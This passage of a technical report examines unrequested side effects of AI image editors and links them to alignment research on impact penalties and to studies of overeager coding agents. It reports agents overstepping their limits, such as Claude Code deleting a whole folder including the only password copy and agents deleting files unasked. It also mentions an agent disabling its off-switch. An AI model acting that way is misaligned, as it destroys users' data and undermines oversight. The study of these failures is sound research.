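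Their supplementary test of gender is less convincing. They report that FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 shifted people towards the stereotypical gender for an occupation in 84% and 86% of cases. But most of the 50 prompts contained a pronoun that matched the stereotype, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that made the lawyer a man might have been following the pronoun rather than the stereotype.

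### Why skin tone is more than a tonal adjustment

Lightening someone's skin changes how the picture represents them, and the NPPA forbids edits that can misrepresent subjects. The edit could pass for a tonal adjustment because it changes only brightness and colour, but under the earlier news profile it would count as a change to identity, which has a high weight and no tolerance.

Pixel measures would rank skin lightening much lower. Suppose the skin covers 10% of a portrait and becomes 20 levels lighter, and nothing else changes. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 20² = 40, which gives a PSNR of about 32 decibels. The earlier example of a background that became 16 levels brighter scored 24 decibels, so by PSNR the harmless background change is the worse of the two.

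If the instruction is to present a person as an executive, software that looks for the object to edit will probably select the whole person, including the face. A score for the area outside the edit region might then exclude the lighter skin.

### Text and small objects

Developers now measure unrequested changes when they compare editors. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (Qiao, Hui and colleagues, February 2026) compares nine editors on requests to change text in a picture. It comes from Xiaohongshu, the company that made FireRed. An AI model scored each editor on whether it made the requested change and whether it avoided unnecessary ones. Higher scores are better in both columns.

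| Editor | Made the requested change | Avoided unnecessary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-Pro (Google) | 9.54 | 9.63 |
| Nano-Banana (Google) | 7.93 | 9.53 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 9.57 | 9.53 |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 8.61 | 9.37 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (Alibaba) | 9.42 | 9.36 |
| FLUX.2-dev (Black Forest Labs) | 7.93 | 8.90 |

Google's newer editor was much better than its predecessor at making the requested change and slightly better at leaving the rest of the picture alone. FLUX.2-dev matched the older Google model on the requested change but made more unnecessary changes. The gaps in the last column are small, and model judges often miss small changes, so the scores do not show that these editors rarely damage a picture. The comparison does not include an OpenAI editor.

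A separate score for spelling compares the characters the editor produced with the wording the user wanted, so it would not detect damage to another label in the picture. Training on such scores can even encourage side effects. Qiao and colleagues explain that a reward based only on correct spelling can lead to oversized letters, which are easier for text-recognition software to read but spoil the layout. They therefore added a penalty for letters of the wrong size or in the wrong place.

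The same report says that FireRed preserved unedited areas better than its rivals in a blind human comparison. That conflicts with the spill rates in Li and Chu's study, where Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed less of the picture than FireRed. The two comparisons used different pictures and measures, so neither shows which editor is better.

Image editors preserve the background better than they preserve objects outside the request. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He et al.) tested editors on EdiVal-Bench, a set of 572 real photographs. The benchmark scores consistency with the source separately for background and for these objects. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 93.78 out of 100 for background and 86.51 for objects, and Step1X-Edit scored 97.32 and 90.73. All four older editors in the comparison scored lower for objects than for background. A large, plain wall can therefore raise an average score even when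 a phone or cup in front of it changes.

### Repeated edits

Users often edit an image in several steps. Each output becomes the next source image, so the editor regenerates the parts the user didn't ask to change with each edit.

*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) tested editors on 252 sequences, each with ten local edits to a real photograph, such as removing an object or changing its colour. Each sequence also included one or two objects that no instruction mentioned. After ten edits, a model judge gave FLUX.2-klein-9B, a fast open editor, an average of 3.03 out of 5 for consistency with the source. The LPIPS distance for the background was 0.351.

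The damage depends on what the user keeps. Dorfman and colleagues found that image quality could survive a long sequence of edits if they kept replacing both the subject and the background. New content replaces the old before errors build up in it, but errors can accumulate in a face or a sign that has to last through ten edits.

Two other benchmarks compare single edits with sequences, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Omni IIE Bench*, all eight open editors had a higher background LPIPS distance in sequences than in single edits. It rose from 0.327 to 0.390 for Qwen-Image-Edit and from 0.259 to 0.344 for Step1X-Edit. But the benchmark measures the distance from a target image made by Google's Nano Banana, not from the source. An editor that preserved every background pixel would still be penalised wherever Nano Banana had changed the background.

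*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of two to five edits, counting a sequence as a success only if every edit succeeded. Alibaba's Qwen-Image succeeded at 65.19% of single requests that specified a number of objects, such as adding two apples, but at 11.52% of the sequences. For colour changes, its success rate fell from 83.33% on single requests to 66.67% on sequences.

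Success rates can fall like this even if damage does not accumulate. If each edit had an independent 65% chance of success, two in a row would succeed 42% of the time and five in a row 12% of the time. The counting result is about what we would expect for five edits, but some sequences were shorter, so independent edits should have done somewhat better. Perhaps counting gets harder because the editor must also keep the objects it added earlier. Independent failures are enough to explain the colour result, because two independent colour edits would both succeed about 69% of the time.

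Ma and colleagues did not measure preservation in the sequences, because the editors' pictures differ after the first edit and someone would have had to mark the next edit region separately for each editor.

Training can reduce the drift. Dorfman and colleagues trained FLUX.2-klein-9B on sequences of ten edits, each made to the model's own previous output, with guidance from a separate teacher model in the same family. The teacher received the clean original and all the instructions so far as one combined request, so it did not inherit the accumulated errors. The consistency score rose from 3.03 to 3.85, and the background distance fell from 0.351 to 0.254. When the teacher also received the previous output, consistency was only 2.81, lower than without any retraining, possibly because the teacher preserved damage in that output.

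Users can try something similar without retraining the editor. If they save the source image and combine their requests into one instruction, the editor regenerates the picture once instead of ten times. A long instruction may be harder to carry out, so they still need to check that the editor made every change.

The retrained editor still makes some unrequested changes. When Dorfman and colleagues told it to make a hiker smile, it also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added.

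### Pasting the original back

The only exact way to protect part of a picture is compositing, which means pasting only the edited area back into the source. A mask marks that area, and everything outside it stays identical to the source, whatever the editor did there. The Westbrook police could have kept the badge and the small area of wall around it from ChatGPT's version, and taken everything else from the officer's photograph. "Diablo" and "Suboxone" would then have stayed readable, and no package would have gone missing. The mask would also have recorded exactly where the picture could have changed, which a log entry such as "added a badge" does not.

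Compositing fails when the request entails changes outside the mask. Suppose someone removes a lamp post with a mask that covers only the post. Pasting the rest of the source image back restores the post's shadow on the pavement and its reflection in a shop window. Enlarging the mask to include both would avoid this, but the editor could then make unrequested changes to the pavement and window. If the request is to switch on a lamp in a dark room, the mask has to cover nearly the whole picture, so compositing protects very little of it.

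The two pictures also have to match where they meet. If the editor brightened the whole frame by 5 levels, the edited patch will stand out against the wall around it. A soft edge hides the join by mixing the two versions, but the pixels in that band then match neither one. Pasting a face back into an edited portrait is harder, because it works only if the head hasn't moved and the lighting hasn't changed.

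Software can also choose which pixels to restore, without needing a mask. A method first used with the editor Emu Edit restores the earlier pixel wherever the change is slight. In Dorfman and colleagues' test of ten edits, it raised the consistency score of FLUX.2-klein-9B from 3.03 to 3.32, but it left remnants of earlier pictures and pale, blocky patches on a wall. For a news editor, it also corrects the wrong side effects. It removes a faint colour shift but keeps the dark outline of a gun where there used to be a phone, because those pixels differ too much from the source.

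### Masks inside the editor

A mask can also influence the picture while the editor is generating it, which gives the network a chance to blend the edited and protected areas. Li and colleagues, who developed the BPM measure, first run an editor normally and use BPM's software to turn the edit region into a mask. Then they run the editor again with a modified prediction at each step:

prediction = n(∅, ∅) + s₁ [n(source, ∅) − n(∅, ∅)] + s₂ [n(source, text) − n(source, ∅)] × M.

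Here n is the network's estimate of the noise, given an image and an instruction, and ∅ means an input is left out. The first bracket, scaled by s₁, pulls the result towards the source, and the second, scaled by s₂, pulls it towards the instruction. M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, so the instruction has no direct influence outside the edit region.

Li and colleagues applied this to three older editors. For InstructPix2Pix, BPM's preservation score rose from 0.792 to 0.927, and its score for making the requested change rose from 0.318 to 0.334. The preservation score uses the same kind of mask as the remedy, so it was likely to improve somewhat. A user study is better evidence. Three people compared the results with and without the mask for 100 requests. By majority vote, they judged the masked version at least as good overall in 91% of cases and better at preserving the area outside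 the edit in 70%.

The protected area is not an exact copy, however, because the editor still regenerates it. He and colleagues go further by putting the source back into the latent grid during generation. Their method, published in November 2026, needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. **Find the relevant cells.** The software checks which parts of the latent grid respond most strongly to the important words in the instruction, then groups cells with similar features.
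2. **Choose where to look.** For a removal, it uses the source image, because the object is there. For an addition, it uses the emerging output. For a replacement, it combines the two.
3. **Clean up the mask.** It keeps the largest connected patch, fills small holes and expands the patch a little.
4. **Restore the source.** At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, it replaces every cell outside the mask with the source latent, mixed with as much noise as the rest of the grid contains at that point. The network learned to work with such mixtures in training, so it can continue from there. The last 13 steps are free to smooth the boundary.

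With this method, Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency score rose from 86.51 to 91.78 for objects outside the request and from 93.78 to 96.96 for background. Its score for following instructions rose slightly, from 70.80 to 71.15. Also restoring the source at step 20 made the pictures look a little less natural, probably because the network had less time to blend the two areas.

Keeping only the largest patch could undo entailed changes. A reflection in a window is usually separate from the object that casts it, so the mask would leave it out and the method would repeatedly restore it. Later steps might remove the reflection, but this isn't guaranteed. He and colleagues also report that the results can look stitched together when the editor changes the viewpoint, because the restored areas still follow the old layout.

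### Describing what to keep

Users of online editors usually cannot change how the editor generates images, but they can change the instruction. Seo and colleagues tested changing the instruction on 500 cases from their audit. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash describe the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and any distinctive features in each source portrait. They put this description before the original instruction and asked the editor to keep those features. The descriptions used visible details, such as "warm medium-brown complexion", and did not name a race.

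For FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most race change, the reported race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits and 0.06 for White portraits. White portraits had little room for improvement because the editor had rarely changed their apparent race.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. FLUX.2-dev's race-change score averaged 1.62 on the 500 cases before the remedy, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could not have fallen by more than 0.62. Yet the falls reported for the seven racial groups average 0.87, and the groups were almost equal in size. Seo and colleagues may have calculated these falls from cases with unusually large changes. Human raters also saw less change in identity when the instruction included a description, so the remedy probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

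The descriptions also reduced the average score for carrying out the request by 0.43 points. The people whose faces the editors change most would also have to do the most work to prevent those changes. Seo and colleagues therefore argue that editors should preserve identity by default.

Developers can train for this directly. During FireRed's training, a face-recognition network converts each face in the predicted picture and in the desired output into a list of numbers, f. The training penalty is

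identity loss = 1 − cosine similarity between f(predicted face) and f(desired face).

The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Qiao and colleagues reduce its weight in the later steps, when the overall structure of the face is settled. But face-recognition software is meant to recognise the same person under different lighting, so this loss might do little to stop an editor from lightening someone's skin. A separate loss for skin colour might be necessary.

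### The cost of preservation

An editor can preserve a picture well by barely editing it. In Ma and colleagues' results, InstructEdit scored highest of ten editors at preserving the area outside the edit region, at 77.08, but it completed only 5.04% of removals, 4.41% of replacements and 3.62% of colour changes. Qwen-Image scored 71.07 on preservation and completed between 78% and 88% of these edits.

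Step1X-Edit shows a milder version of the same pattern. In He and colleagues' comparison, it preserved more of the image than Qwen-Image-Edit (overall consistency scores of 94.03 and 90.14) but followed instructions less well (59.09 and 70.80). In the portrait audit, a later version of Step1X-Edit changed people's apparent race least often but also ignored the most requests.

The conflict arises partly because information that helps an editor preserve the rest of the picture can also interfere with the edit. Dorfman and colleagues tried showing their retrained editor the original photograph at each editing turn, along with the latest version. It preserved more of the original but undid earlier edits. A stool it had made yellow turned blue again, and a green ball went back to red. GRAG, another method in He and colleagues' comparison, adjusts the network's attention to keep edits local. It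 made Qwen-Image-Edit preserve more but carry out fewer requests.

The table compares the measured gains and losses. Higher scores are better, but each study uses its own scales, so changes are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy and editor | Preservation | Carrying out the request |
|---|---|---|
| Mask guidance, InstructPix2Pix (Li and colleagues) | 0.792 → 0.927 | 0.318 → 0.334 |
| Task-aware localisation, Qwen-Image-Edit (He and colleagues) | 90.14 → 94.37 | 70.80 → 71.15 |
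| GRAG, Qwen-Image-Edit (He and colleagues) | 90.14 → 93.33 | 70.80 → 67.31 |
| Training on its own outputs, FLUX.2-klein-9B (Dorfman and colleagues) | 3.03 → 3.85 | 3.31 → 3.38 |
| Also showing the retrained editor the original (Dorfman and colleagues) | 3.85 → 4.08 | 3.38 → 2.80 |

Three of the five remedies improved preservation without lowering the other score, so much of the damage was avoidable. That score fell when a remedy also held back changes the user wanted.

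Combining the two scores can penalize an editor that changes nothing, depending on the formula. With a simple average, such an editor would get (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. EdiVal-Bench's overall score is in effect the geometric mean, √(instruction following × consistency), which would be 0. By this measure, GRAG slightly lowered Qwen-Image-Edit's overall score, from 79.89 to 79.26. Users still need to see both scores, because the geometric mean is the same for an editor with 80 and 80 as for one with 64 and 100.

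Separate averages for making the requested edit and for avoiding unrequested changes do not show how often an editor does both in the same picture. In the portrait audit, FLUX.2-dev carried out 92.0% of requests and changed apparent race in 13.4% of outputs. The share of outputs that made the requested edit without changing apparent race was therefore between 78.6%, if every race change happened in a successful edit, and 86.6%, if as many as possible happened in failed edits. The same calculation gives 84.7% to 90.8% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and 66.2% to 74.2% for Step1X-Edit-v1p2. Step1X-Edit had the lowest share of the three, although it changed apparent race least often.

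## How far this resembles side-effect minimisation in AI alignment

An image editor has to make one change and leave the rest of the picture alone, much as a robot tidying an office has to leave the rest of the room alone. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, studied the robot's problem years before instruction-based editors became common. Their early papers are about agents, AI systems that act step by step in a real or simulated world. This report draws the analogy with image editing.

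In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a harmful side effect. A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will probably break the vase, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. An objective about one aspect of a room may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects". The paper expects most side effects to be harmful, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

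The standard training objective for image editors also lacks a separate term for preservation, but this omission matters less because the training examples show the whole desired output. An error in the background therefore increases the training loss, whereas breaking the vase does not reduce the robot's reward.

### Choosing a baseline

An impact penalty subtracts a measure of change from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the total reward at each step as

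r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the cost of a difference. The designer has to choose both a baseline and a measure.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world from its starting state, so under two of the three measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*.

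The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can cause *offsetting*. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation until the episode ends after 20 steps. If the penalty were 1 point per step and the agent rescued the vase on the second step, it would lose about 18 points by leaving the vase safe. It could keep the 50 points and avoid most of the penalty by putting the vase straight back on the belt.

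The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for moving a vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on a moving belt, the designer also has to simulate what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the stepwise baseline can give an agent no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. In the paper's example, an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the expected damage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing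 with inaction from the beginning, the baseline that caused offsetting in the earlier experiments. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both cancel the effect of an earlier action, but people would want the agent to do only the first.

### Measuring the change

The choice of measure matters too, as a gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards. Even then, it can't restore the starting state exactly, because after pushing the box back it would be standing on the wrong side of it. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

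*Relative reachability* measures how much the agent has reduced its ability to reach every possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)).

Here S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose there are 100 states. Pushing the box to the right puts 4 of them out of reach, and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach. The deviations are 0.04 and 0.60, so with β = 10 the penalties are 0.4 and 6. If the safer route takes two more steps and each step loses the agent 1 point, the agent still scores 3.6 points more by taking it. The numbers of states are invented, but Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability led the agent to take the safer route with all three baselines.

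Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure what the agent could still achieve instead of which states it could still reach. Their method, AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to earn under auxiliary goal i after that action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose an agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 under three auxiliary goals after doing nothing. If pushing the box into a corner reduces only the second value, to 1, the fraction is 5/20 = 0.25.

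Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to protect the box. They think this works because damage that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others. They also penalise gains in what the agent can achieve. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue more goals than one that people have switched off, so penalising only losses would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

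*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for adding or removing certain cells, and its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells unrelated to the task. The paper compared the AUP agent with one that had no penalty and one that lost reward whenever cells differed from their initial values.

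| Task | Does the world change by itself? | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | Plain distance penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, easy version | No | 28% | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Removing cells | No | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Adding cells, with more green cells to damage | No | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Adding cells while others appear at random | Yes | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

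In the last task, AUP also earned 11% more task reward than the agent without a penalty. The plain distance penalty often prevented side effects better than AUP when the world was static, as a photograph is. However, Turner and colleagues attribute this partly to the side-effect score, which in a static world also measured how much the green cells had changed and so was closely related to the distance being penalised.

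The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. It adds a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and a smaller constant before then. Vᵢ(s) is γ raised to the number of steps needed to complete task i, where γ is slightly less than 1, so Vᵢ(s) is 0 if the task is impossible. If the agent breaks the vase, it loses the reward for every future task that needs a vase.

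This formula would give the agent a reason to save the sushi for a later task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's current state, s, with the state that would have come about by default, s′. In a world without chance events, the value of each task becomes min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)). The customer would have eaten the sushi by default, so the agent gets no reward for saving it. They proved that this version never rewards interference in such a world. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, an approximate version that used a neural network reduced side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04.

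### Inferring what people want to keep

All of these methods penalise unusual or irreversible changes, including some that people would welcome. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to work out which changes people would mind. For example, if someone has lived in a room for months and the vase is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it.

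Suppose a careless person would have had a 50% chance of breaking the vase by now, and a careful person a 2% chance. If a robot starts by treating both kinds of person as equally likely, an intact vase raises the probability that the person is careful to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

Five intact vases would raise it to about 97% if the chances of breaking them were independent. Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies similar reasoning to whole sequences of actions. It looks for the preferences θ that make the observed state s₀ most likely,

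θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ),

after considering all the ways in which a person could have produced that state.

One test included a moving toy train that would break if the robot stepped on it. A robot penalised for any departure from the starting state broke the train at once to keep it in the same place, while Shah and colleagues' robot left it running. In another test, the train needed a new battery from time to time. Penalties on change discouraged a robot from using one, but Shah and colleagues' robot saw that a battery was missing and the train was still running, and inferred that the owner wanted to keep it going.

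The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, because an intact vase was then no evidence of care, and the robot broke it. The original algorithm also needed a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to learn replacements for both, and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single observed state.

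A photograph may contain similar clues. Seized packages laid out on a countertop suggest that someone wanted each one seen, so an editor could infer that it shouldn't remove any. But people arrange only part of what a photograph shows. The pier that an editor deleted in Wu and colleagues' study mattered to the photograph's owner, but if it was just part of the background, the editor could have inferred as little about its importance from its position as the robot could about the distant vase.

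### The source image as a baseline

Editing a photograph avoids several of the baseline problems. The source image is known exactly and doesn't change by itself, so an editor that preserves it can't interfere with a change that would have happened anyway, such as the customer eating the sushi. There is also no need to simulate what would have happened without the edit, because the source file would have stayed the same.

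The problems can return if someone chooses a different baseline or makes several edits in a row.

| Baseline for an agent | What can go wrong | Counterpart in editing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference with other people or natural processes | The source image | In a series of edits, earlier requests look like damage |
| Inaction | Offsetting | The output of a no-op edit | Damage the editor does to every picture goes uncounted |
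| Stepwise inaction | Some delayed effects go uncorrected | The output of the previous edit | Small errors accumulate |

Doing nothing in a gridworld leaves the agent's surroundings alone, but a no-op edit still changes the image. A developer who used the no-op output as the baseline would therefore excuse the changes an editor makes on every run. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a self-driving car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill the passenger's coffee, so a penalty measured against inaction wouldn't discourage the car from spilling it.

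Something like offsetting returns when a photograph is edited several times. For example, Dorfman and colleagues' retrained editor received the original photograph at every turn and undid earlier edits. Comparing each output only with the previous one would avoid this, but each small error would then become part of the next baseline. The side-effect score instead needs to compare the latest output with the original and exclude everything that any of the instructions requested or entailed. This is easier for a photograph than for a house, because the original and all the instructions can be saved.

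### Restoring a file and correcting a belief

Relative reachability and AUP penalise reversible changes lightly, such as moving a crate that the agent can usually move back. If this principle were applied directly to image files, almost any edit would get a light penalty. The police can undo any edit in seconds if the original is still on the officer's phone, whether the edit shifted the grey of a countertop or removed half the evidence.

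Restoring the file does not undo what people have come to believe. Someone who saw the altered picture of Levy Armstrong's arrest might never see the original, and even a viewer who sees both may keep a false impression. A penalty based on reversibility would therefore have to account for the picture's viewers as well as its pixels.

The idea of future tasks suggests a way to do this. For a news photograph or a piece of evidence, the future tasks could be questions that someone might want to answer from the picture, such as how many packages were on the counter or what a man was holding. One possible penalty is

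Σ_q w_q × max(0, A_q(source) − A_q(output)),

where A_q is the share of viewers who correctly answer question q from the picture, and w_q is the question's weight. If everyone recognises the phone in the source and only 10% think it is a phone in the output, the loss for that question is 0.9. A slightly brighter background would change few answers, so this penalty would rank the two edits much as the professional rules do, unlike the spill rate.

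This formula would miss some invented detail. If a number plate is unreadable in the source and an AI upscaler draws a sharp but wrong number, the share of correct answers is close to zero both before and after upscaling, so there is no penalty. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses, which suggests a partial remedy. A second measure could record how confident viewers are in their answers and penalise any increase that the source doesn't justify. A useful sharpening filter might also make viewers more confident, so someone would still have to decide whether the source contained the detail.

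### Entailed effects, weights and inaction

In alignment research, the standard example of an entailed change is breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues handle it by weighing the reward against the penalty. If the omelette earns 50 points and breaking the eggs carries a penalty of 9, the agent still makes the omelette. If breaking a vase saves the agent only one step, the penalty outweighs the gain.

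This balance works less well for pictures because nothing forces them to obey the laws of physics. A robot that removes a real lamp post removes its shadow too, but an image editor can remove the post and leave the shadow behind. If the reward depends only on the post and the penalty counts every other difference, the editor scores best by leaving the shadow. Raising the reward for removing the post does not help, because the editor gets that reward whether or not it removes the shadow. The designer must either exclude the shadow from the penalty or include its removal in the task. The distinction between entailed and unrequested changes therefore matters even more for an image editor than for a robot.

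The choice of weights is also unresolved. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, although people care about some states much more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. AUP partly avoids choosing weights by using random goals, but this may not work for photographs. A random function of all the pixels would depend mainly on large areas, so changing the name on a badge would hardly affect it. In SafeLife, auxiliary goals based on a random function of the game screen usually worked less well than those based on a learned summary of it. The professional rules are a better starting point because they specify which small details matter.

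Strong penalties can also make an agent do nothing, much like the editors that score well on preservation by ignoring requests. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn anything under its auxiliary goals. The penalty fraction is then 1. The goal is worth 1 point, so the reward for finishing is

1 − λ.

If λ is greater than 1, the agent earns a negative reward for finishing, and it never reached the goal at these settings. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent completes its task. A developer could similarly start with a strict preservation setting and relax it until the requested change appears.

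*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ automatically while the system is in use. The method uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that can limit how often errors occur, to guarantee a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. An editing service might use it to keep the rate of altered names below a chosen level. The service would have to find out which names had changed, though, and both people and model judges miss some changes.

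### How developers state the demand

Developers also state the demand in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Its proposed remedies include considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking a question when necessary.

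OpenAI classes the deleted desktop as a case of misaligned goals, because the assistant pursued the wrong objective. It has a separate category for execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. To limit these errors, it recommends precautions that include controlling side effects and staying within bounds. The Westbrook edit fits the second category better, since ChatGPT did add the badge.

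The document also calls for extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This principle is close to the one behind relative reachability, but the document gives no formula for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models acting as agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". For an image editor, these two demands can conflict. A user who asks for a better-looking portrait leaves the editor to decide most of the details, and any detail it changes may be one the user wanted to keep.

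Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its model Claude to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Anthropic's summary of the document puts broad safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Turner and colleagues had a similar concern when they designed AUP to give an agent no reason to disable its off-switch.

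A rule written in words lets a model treat deleting a file as worse than renaming one without anyone assigning a number to each. But nobody can calculate from the text what the model will do. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

### Unrequested actions by coding agents

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands on a computer. Researchers have begun to measure their side effects much as others measure those of image editors. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests of four agent products on 500 harmless tasks. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

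Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if

- the request did not authorise it, either explicitly or implicitly, and
- it changed something or read something sensitive.

The first condition plays the same role as removing requested and entailed changes from the list of differences. The second is broader than image editing needs, because an agent can do harm by reading a password without changing any files.

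The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in all four products. The last column gives the share of tasks completed.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
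| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same model behaved very differently depending on the software around it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates without completing fewer tasks, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. This resembles compositing, where the software limits what the editor can alter. The rates may be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

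Telling the agent what it was allowed to do also helped. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 was never overeager when the request stated its permitted scope, but was overeager in 17.1% of runs when the request did not. The difference fell to 2.6 percentage points in the larger set of scenarios, which also varied in other ways, so the larger effect is what a clear statement can achieve in favourable cases. Similarly, Seo and colleagues reduced unrequested changes to faces by describing the features to keep.

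*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared files before and after coding tasks, which is even closer to comparing a source image with an output. When the agent smolagents, running GPT-5, had to write a missing function, it altered the accompanying description, which should have stayed the same, in 50.5% of cases. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%. In tasks that involved deleting a file or moving a function to a different file, smolagents with GPT-5 deleted at least one file without being asked in 24% of cases. Some of these tasks required the agent to work out which file did not belong in a folder, so it may sometimes have deleted the wrong one.

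Like the spill rate, these percentages do not measure severity, so they do not distinguish a harmless rewording of a description from the deletion of the only copy of a file. Do and colleagues reduced the average rate of misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands by giving the agents guidelines and purpose-built tools. The agents also completed more tasks. Similarly, some remedies for image editors improved preservation without making the editors worse at following instructions.

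Users may not look for damage if the task appears to have succeeded. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases where an agent completes a harmless task but also causes damage, for example by deleting unrelated files. The Westbrook picture is an example from image editing, since the new badge gave the officer little reason to reread the labels.

Vague requests also cause trouble for both kinds of system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests what agents do when an instruction leaves the operation, its target or its scope unstated. It names missing context as a main cause of incidents in which coding agents took irreversible actions on working systems. An image editor told to "make it look better" has to guess too, but the user can discard a bad guess if the original still exists.

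### Could image editing serve as a test bed?

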